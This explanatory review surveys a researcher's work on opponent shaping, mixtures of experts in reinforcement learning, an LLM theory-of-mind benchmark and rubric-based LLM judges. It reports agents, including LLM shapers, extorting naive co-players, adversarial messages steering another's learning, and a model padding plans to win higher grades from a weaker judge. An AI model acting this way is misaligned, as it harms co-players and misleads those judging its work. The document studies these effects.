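Khan and colleagues call the CoinGame inadequate for studying behaviour that extends over many steps, for two reasons. First, an experienced agent can reach all the coins before a new co-player does, so the co-player never gets the rewards it would need to learn. Giving each agent a view centred on itself helped with this. Second, the current board can show what the agents did earlier. If both agents and a coin are on the same square, then almost certainly both went for the same coin and a new one appeared on top of them, so one of them must have defected. An agent can respond to that without memory, which is why Good Shepherd, which has none, did better there than Shaper.

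These are good reasons not to use the CoinGame as a test of memory, but they don't explain the co-player's loss. A naive learner with a head start left its co-player at −0.30, so experience alone is far from enough to explain −3.35. In the same game, M-FOS left both sides better off than independent learning did.

### More players and more experience

All these games have two players. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to groups of three to five players in four games. One Shaper among naive learners generally raised the group's total reward. It often did so by exploiting the others, as it did in every three-player game. The advantage shrank as groups grew, particularly in games where players benefit from cooperating only if most of them do.

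Adding Shapers had opposite effects in different games. In Snowdrift, where one player has to clear a road that everyone uses, extra Shapers raised the total because they could more easily leave the shovelling to a naive learner. In the IPD, the total was highest when about a third of the players were Shapers, and it fell when they were the majority because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.

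*Advantage Alignment*, a 2025 method by Duque and colleagues, handles larger groups differently. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the method as adding one term to ordinary reinforcement learning, which multiplies how well the agent has done so far by how much an action benefits each co-player. The agent will therefore favour actions that help the others if it has done well, and actions that hurt them if it has done badly.

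Another follow-up asked how much experience M-FOS needs. Fung, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, with Willi among the authors, replaced its networks with tables, which are easier to analyse. They proved that a certain amount of experience is enough to get close to the best possible meta-policy, up to a constant error. For an agent that remembers h steps of play, this amount grows with

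(|S||A|)²ⁿʰ

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions in the inner game and n is the number of players. One-shot matching pennies has one situation, two actions and two players, so the expression becomes 16ʰ, and each extra step of memory multiplies the requirement by 16. Experiments with memories of two to four steps grew at about that rate. Matching pennies was also the only game they could test, as the tables for anything more complex did not fit in memory. The proof sets an upper limit for one tabular method, so a neural network that generalises between similar situations might need far less.

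In a third project, *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), the agent cannot act in the game and can only attach messages to what a learner observes. The messages don't change the rewards or how the environment works, and a learner could in principle ignore them, but they still made learning faster or much slower, depending on the sender's aim. In a talk abstract, Foerster asked how agents can interfere with or support another's learning without acting in its environment. The paper proposes filtering out information that outsiders might control, and calls for stronger defences.

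### The software

Every trial contains a whole training run for the co-player, so this research needs very fast simulation. Willi helped write two open-source packages for it, both built on JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on graphics processors. One of them, *Pax* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2022), runs experiments on shaping and on multi-agent learning more generally. UCL DARK explains the name on its *Pax* page as "a period of peace that has been forced on a large area".

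*JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) is a later and larger package that collects many standard multi-agent games and learning algorithms. It trains agents about 14 times faster than earlier software, or up to 12,500 times faster when many training runs go in parallel. Willi led the work on its STORM games, the "in the Matrix" games under a new name, and helped with the design discussions and speed tests. STORM places its coins at random, so agents can't succeed by memorising a route.

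### Cooperation or exploitation

The main objection to this line of work is that the same method, rewarded only for its own score, produces cooperation in one game and exploitation in another. Khan, Willi and their co-authors acknowledge in the Shaper paper's ethics statement that shaping "can be used for good and bad", but reply that it has so far tended to lead learning agents to more prosocial outcomes. They add that systems such as self-driving cars may one day learn while in use, so researchers should understand how such learners affect each other, and that studying shaping helps to prevent its misuse. They think immediate harm is unlikely because practical applications are still limited.

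Their results support the claim about prosocial outcomes in some games and contradict it in others. Both players gained in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary iterated version (IPD), the naive learner scored −2.8 with Shaper, compared with −2.0 with another naive learner. In the CoinGame, it lost 3.35 points when it would otherwise have roughly broken even. The statement cites tit-for-tat in the IPD as evidence that shaping is prosocial, but that result came from shapers playing each other. M-FOS and Shaper both exploited naive learners in the IPD.

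Some of the disagreement is about what counts as prosocial. When Shaper replaces one of two naive learners in the ordinary IPD, the players' combined reward rises from −4.0 to −2.9, but the remaining naive learner is worse off. The change looks like an improvement if only the total is considered.

The rules of the game probably explain much of the difference. In the grid version, the agents can't earn anything until both hold a coin, so Shaper benefits from a co-player that learns quickly. In the CoinGame, Shaper needs only the coins the co-player leaves behind. If that is right, the shared gains come more from the game than from the method, and there is little reason to expect them where the stronger agent doesn't need its partner.

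*The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a Cooperative AI Foundation post on which Willi and several co-authors gave comments, says bluntly that M-FOS will extort weaker learners unless its designers give it a team reward. When its aim was to maximise the average reward of all players, M-FOS led every co-player in the test to cooperate fully. The post defends publication by comparing it to computer security, where researchers disclose weaknesses so that others can fix them.

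The team reward works, but the owner of an M-FOS agent lacks an incentive to choose it. Against a naive learner in the IPD, it would lower the agent's score from −0.51 to about −1. The Cooperative AI Foundation recognises this and looks to policymakers to provide the incentive. It also suggests that wider use of M-FOS could itself offer protection, since M-FOS agents cooperate with each other. But the transition could harm those still using naive learners, because *Leading the Pack* found that naive learners in the IPD suffered most when shapers were in the majority.

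The need for prior training also limits both the benefits and the harm. Willi concedes in his thesis that Shaper must train with its eventual co-players, or at least with ones that learn in much the same way. LOLA and COLA can shape a co-player as they go, but they need access to its internals, which Shaper does not. Someone using Shaper to exploit another learner would also have to train it beforehand, though this may not be hard if the target uses a common algorithm such as PPO, as the naive learners in these experiments did.

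Khan and colleagues trained Shaper only against naive learners, and its results with other shapers in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma varied widely. Paired with the Good Shepherd, Shaper earned 28.61, more than it got with naive learners, while the Good Shepherd earned 20.23. Two Shapers earned about 16 each. With an M-FOS agent, the rewards were only 7.32 and 5.08, about what naive learners get on their own. Willi suggests training against a much wider range of co-players, which the faster STORM games would make practical.

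## Larger networks and the turn to language models

In the second half of his doctorate, Willi turned from studying how agents interact to studying why a single agent often performs worse with a larger network. Two 2024 papers on this subject, written with Johan Obando-Ceron, Pablo Samuel Castro and others, are linked to his internship at Google DeepMind.

### Why larger agents often do worse

In most of machine learning, a larger network makes better predictions if it has enough data. Reinforcement learning doesn't follow this pattern reliably, partly because of how the agents learn. In a value-based agent, a network estimates Q(x, a), the total discounted reward that will follow from taking action a in situation x. Training moves each estimate towards

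r + γ max Q(x′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, x′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The target includes the network's own estimate, so it shifts as the network learns. The data shift too, because they come from the agent's changing behaviour. Under these conditions many neurons go dormant, meaning that they hardly respond to any input, and the network loses some of its ability to learn. Adding neurons doesn't help much if the agent can't use the ones it has.

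### How a soft mixture of experts routes its inputs

A mixture of experts replaces a layer with several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that divides the input among them. In language models, the router usually sends each token, a word or part of a word, to one or a few experts. This all-or-nothing routing can make training unstable and leave some experts unused. The soft version, which Joan Puigcerver and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives every expert a blend of all the tokens.

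An agent that plays Atari games sees pixels rather than words. Its first layers turn the screen into a grid of positions, each described by a list of numbers, and Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, treated each position as a token. The routing then works as follows:

1. Each expert has one or more input slots, and each slot j has a learned vector φj. The router scores token xi for that slot by multiplying the two: sij = xi · φj.
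2. The scores become weights that add up to 1 across the tokens, Dij = exp(sij) / Σk exp(skj). The slot receives the weighted average of all the tokens.
3. Each expert processes the contents of its slots.
4. The output for token i is a weighted average of the results from all the slots, with weights Cij = exp(sij) / Σk exp(sik).

If a slot scores two tokens 0 and 1.1, it receives a blend of one quarter of the first and three quarters of the second. The blend changes smoothly with φj, so ordinary gradient descent can train the router.

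### Atari results

Obando-Ceron and colleagues replaced the second-to-last layer of the network with a mixture of up to eight experts, each as large as the original layer. For comparison, they widened the ordinary layer by the same factor. They tested DQN, the 2015 algorithm that learned Atari games from pixels, and Rainbow, a stronger successor. Each agent trained for 200 million steps on each of 20 games, with five runs per game.

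Rainbow's score rose by 20% as the number of soft experts went from one to eight, but fell by about 40% when the ordinary layer was made eight times wider. DQN also improved with more soft experts. A router that sent each token to a single expert helped only Rainbow, and adding experts brought no further gain. The soft mixture still outperformed the ordinary network on the full set of 60 games, but it made no real difference when agents had only 100,000 interactions to learn from.

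The soft mixture performed just as well when the researchers shrank the experts until all eight together were about the size of the original layer. They therefore credited much of the gain to structured sparsity, the division of a layer into separate blocks. Networks with experts also had almost no dormant neurons, though the researchers did not claim that this caused the gain. Rainbow improved even with a single expert, which fitted the sparsity explanation poorly because there was nothing to divide.

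Obando-Ceron, Ghada Sokar and Willi share first authorship. Willi says in his thesis that he helped develop the idea of using these mixtures to scale value-based agents, implemented expert modules, ran part of the main Atari experiments and helped with the writing. Obando-Ceron and Castro led the experiments and the writing, and Sokar wrote early versions of the code.

### Several games at once

Willi had a larger role in *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL Settings*, sharing first authorship with Obando-Ceron. He developed the idea with Foerster, built the set-ups, designed and ran the experiments, and led the analysis. If shifting targets and data are what damage large networks, changing the game during training should worsen the damage and show more clearly whether experts help.

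The agents used PPO, which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. They played simplified versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Asterix. In one setup they trained on all three games at every step, and in the other they trained on one game after another, in two rounds. The table shows average normalised scores over ten runs for a design with three experts, each a full copy of the original network.

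| Routing | Games together | Games in sequence | Dormant neurons, games in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no experts | 0.63 | 0.46 | 62% |
| One expert assigned to each game | 0.70 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Soft mixture | 0.72 | 0.53 | 25% |
| Router picks a single expert | 0.51 | 0.39 | 39% |

The soft router did as well as a separate network for each game when it trained on the games together, even without information about which game was which. When it trained on them in sequence, it mostly forgot earlier games. Identifying the current game for the router lowered its score slightly, from 0.53 to 0.47. The last row of the table suggests that dormant neurons are only part of the problem, since picking a single expert produced fewer dormant neurons than the ordinary network but a lower score.

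The mixture also had about three times as many parameters as the ordinary network, so the table doesn't separate the effect of routing from that of size. When agents trained on only one game, experts didn't significantly improve overall performance. Willi notes that three small games are a narrow test and that he can't fully explain why different routers suit the two training schedules.

### What the experts contributed

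Later work has confirmed that the soft mixture lets value-based agents use larger networks, but has largely overturned the original explanation of why. In *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) tested the method's components separately on the same 20 Atari games. One large expert performed as well as several smaller ones, and the experts in a mixture were largely redundant. Most of the benefit came from dividing the image into tokens, whereas an ordinary network flattens it into one long list and discards its spatial layout. Castro and two other authors from the original paper co-wrote this study, but Willi did not.

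Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then traced the problem to the connection between the image-processing layers and the layer after them. Suppose the grid has 10 × 10 positions with 32 numbers each. After flattening, every neuron in the next layer needs 3,200 weights. If the network first averages each of the 32 numbers over all positions, a neuron needs only 32 weights. This simple averaging performed better than the more elaborate methods and required less computation.

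A newer comparison on 16 games, in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), supports this. The soft mixture handled sharper images much better than the standard network, but a simple network with pooling, which is this kind of averaging, beat both. *Stop Regressing* (2024) found that changing the training objective to treat value estimation as classification raised the soft mixture's scores by a constant factor, regardless of the number of experts. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that scaling remains difficult in general and lists the soft mixture as one of several partial remedies.

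However, the token explanation cannot account for the results with several games, because each game state in those experiments was a single token. Every expert therefore received the same input, and the router could only weight their outputs.

### The thesis looks back from the age of language models

All the agents described so far began with random networks and learned everything from their games. In the last chapter of his thesis, Willi calls for such work, including his own, to be re-evaluated in light of language models. Agents built on these models start with a great deal of knowledge and some ability to reason, plan and even model other minds.

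Willi argues that opponent shaping remains relevant because agents built on language models still affect how others behave and learn. These agents may adapt through the text they are given (in-context learning) or through fine-tuning. An agent might therefore shape its co-players with strategic prompts, with learned strategies for adapting to them, or by influencing their fine-tuning. Willi expects the need for well-founded methods to grow, and thinks the ideas behind COLA and Shaper will probably be essential in some form.

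In his work on mixtures of experts, Willi argues that future agents will need to manage greater complexity, whether they are reinforcement learners, fine-tuned language models or hybrids. Mixtures have already helped language models reach trillions of parameters, and he presents his results as evidence that they can help similarly in reinforcement learning. He also suggests thinking of the experts as a team of agents inside the network, with the router as coordinator. The finding that one expert can perform as well as several weakens this comparison, at least for agents that learn a single game.

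Willi then raises three questions, which he leaves open. Can an agent combine a language model's knowledge with reinforcement learning's ability to adapt and optimise? How might opponent shaping work on pretrained models that interact with each other or with people? Could the lessons from mixtures of experts produce agents that are good at both individual reasoning and strategy? He concludes that cooperation and competition in open-ended settings remain a grand challenge, for which his work provides "essential building blocks". He had not tested an agent that combined the two halves of the thesis, but he calls this a promising next step.

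### Whether language models understand their co-players

An agent that influences others through prompts would benefit from knowing what those others know. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a word game to test whether agents can work this out. The paper lists all three at both Oxford and Meta's research lab FAIR, which places Willi at Meta by August 2025.

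In Decrypto, Alice and Bob share four numbered secret words, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob and an eavesdropper, Eve, both guess the code, which is then revealed. Eve wins if she guesses right twice or Bob guesses wrong twice, while Alice and Bob win by surviving eight turns, so Alice has to consider what Bob and Eve each know. The game needs no mathematics or spatial reasoning, so a poor score is less likely to come from other weaknesses.

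Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games played by human pairs, with Llama 3.1-70B as Eve. They then replayed the human hints with language models in Bob's place.

| Bob | Games won | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 17% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 3% | 4.7 |

Ten games is a small sample, and the hints came from people who were playing with a human partner. The models were much better at eavesdropping. The human pairs won only 20% of the replayed games when Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 played Eve.

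The benchmark also adapts tests that psychologists use with children. In one, a model playing Alice predicts what Eve will guess. Eve guessed correctly about 52% of the time, but every model except Llama predicted that she would succeed on nearly every turn. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve can only guess at random, and after a reminder that she didn't know the secret words. If Alice expected Eve to succeed, she should have chosen other hints. Llama did better on this measure than newer reasoning models, though it was worse at predicting Eve's exact guess. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

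The thesis appears to cite this paper as evidence that language models have an emerging theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, but the results only partly support that. Most models could recognise that someone without the answer would have held a different belief, but none could reconstruct their own earlier guess more than 10% of the time.

### Shaping between language models

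Shaping may not require much understanding of this kind. M-FOS and Shaper learned it by trial and error, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* applied the same approach to Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters. Both players were copies of the model, and each answered with a single token, such as C or D. The naive learner received the rules and the last round, and updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also received a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes.

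The table gives average rewards per round after training. Mutual defection is worth 1 here. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can hunt a hare alone.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, then naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
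| IPD with a bonus for the shaper when both cooperate | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

The shaper exploited its co-player in the IPD more severely than M-FOS ever did, leaving it with a tenth of what it could have secured by always defecting. The shaper did equally well against co-players that began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Extra information without the slower updates did not produce the effect. The stag hunt again shows that shaping helps both sides when the shaper needs its partner.

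In the IPD, cooperation required changing the shaper's rewards. The researchers considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the co-player defects.

These experiments show that one language model can shape another's fine-tuning in very simple games. They used one small model and allowed no conversation, so they did not test Willi's suggestion about strategic prompts.

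Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied adaptation within a game. Their agents were small sequence models that chose each action based on all play so far and had no pretraining on language. In an IPD of 100 rounds, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed policies drawn at random, without being told which kind of co-player it faced. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms. They came to defect against each other if they trained only against each other, or if the researchers identified the co-player at the start.

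Further experiments, with ten runs each, traced the cause:

1. An agent that trained only against fixed policies learned to identify its co-player during the game and switch to the best response.
2. The researchers froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, exploiting the frozen agent's habit of adapting.
3. When two extortioners trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

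This supports Willi's view that shaping matters for agents that adapt in context. The agents also need no built-in assumption about how a co-player learns, which avoids the problem he had tackled with COLA. But the second step also implies that a model can be open to extortion even if its weights never change, as long as it adapts in context. Weis and colleagues expect their results to carry over to large pretrained models, which already learn in context and train on varied data, but they tested only small models on one game.

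### Training where nobody can check the answer

At Meta, Willi has worked on a different problem, how to train language models with reinforcement learning when a computer can't simply check their answers. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer and assign the reward. Research plans and essays have to be judged for quality, and human judges are slow and expensive. The Meta papers use a language model as the judge and give it a rubric, a list of criteria for grading an answer. Willi is the fourth of eleven authors on one paper and the seventh of nine on another, so it is hard to tell from them what he contributed individually.

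Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. Another language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each of a set of published papers. Qwen3-30B received only the goal. A frozen copy of it also received the criteria and graded the plan, which is easier than writing one. The reward was the share of criteria that the plan met, with a penalty for plans over 750 words.

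To check the result, 25 machine learning experts compared plans from before and after training. Three experts judged each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of goals according to the abstract, or in 70% of individual judgements according to the results section. The average score rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts found the trained model's plans more thorough but less feasible, preferring them on feasibility only 36% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study doesn't show whether they would work.

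During training, the frozen copy's grades kept rising, but after about 120 steps the grades from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have led the weaker frozen copy to grade them too highly. The researchers therefore used the version of the model from step 100.

Better rubrics are one way to make a judge harder to fool. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the better answer in each of 350 pairs from JudgeBench. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, and only 42.9% with one it had written from the question alone. Their method raised its accuracy to 73.3%. The method starts with eight sample answers and splits any criterion that more than two of them satisfy, since such a criterion does little to tell answers apart. It then removes duplicates and gives less weight to criteria that tend to agree. Much of the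 gain on this test came from showing the rubric writer sample answers, which alone brought accuracy to 66.8%. On a larger set of human preferences, that step alone made GPT-4o slightly less accurate than it was with no rubric, while the full method raised its accuracy from 67.1% to 73.7%.

*Balanced Accuracy*, another Meta paper that Willi co-wrote, is about how to evaluate such judges. It uses a measure that calculates accuracy separately for each class of answer and then averages the results, so that high accuracy on a common class doesn't obscure errors on a rare one.

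These methods still need an outside standard. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model to decide when to stop, and they acknowledge that developers of the most capable models would have to use human experts instead. Shen and colleagues need only a weaker model for comparison, because their method discards any criterion that favours the weaker model's answers. Developers of the most capable models could therefore use it too, but it could discard a sound criterion when the weaker model happened to give the better answer.
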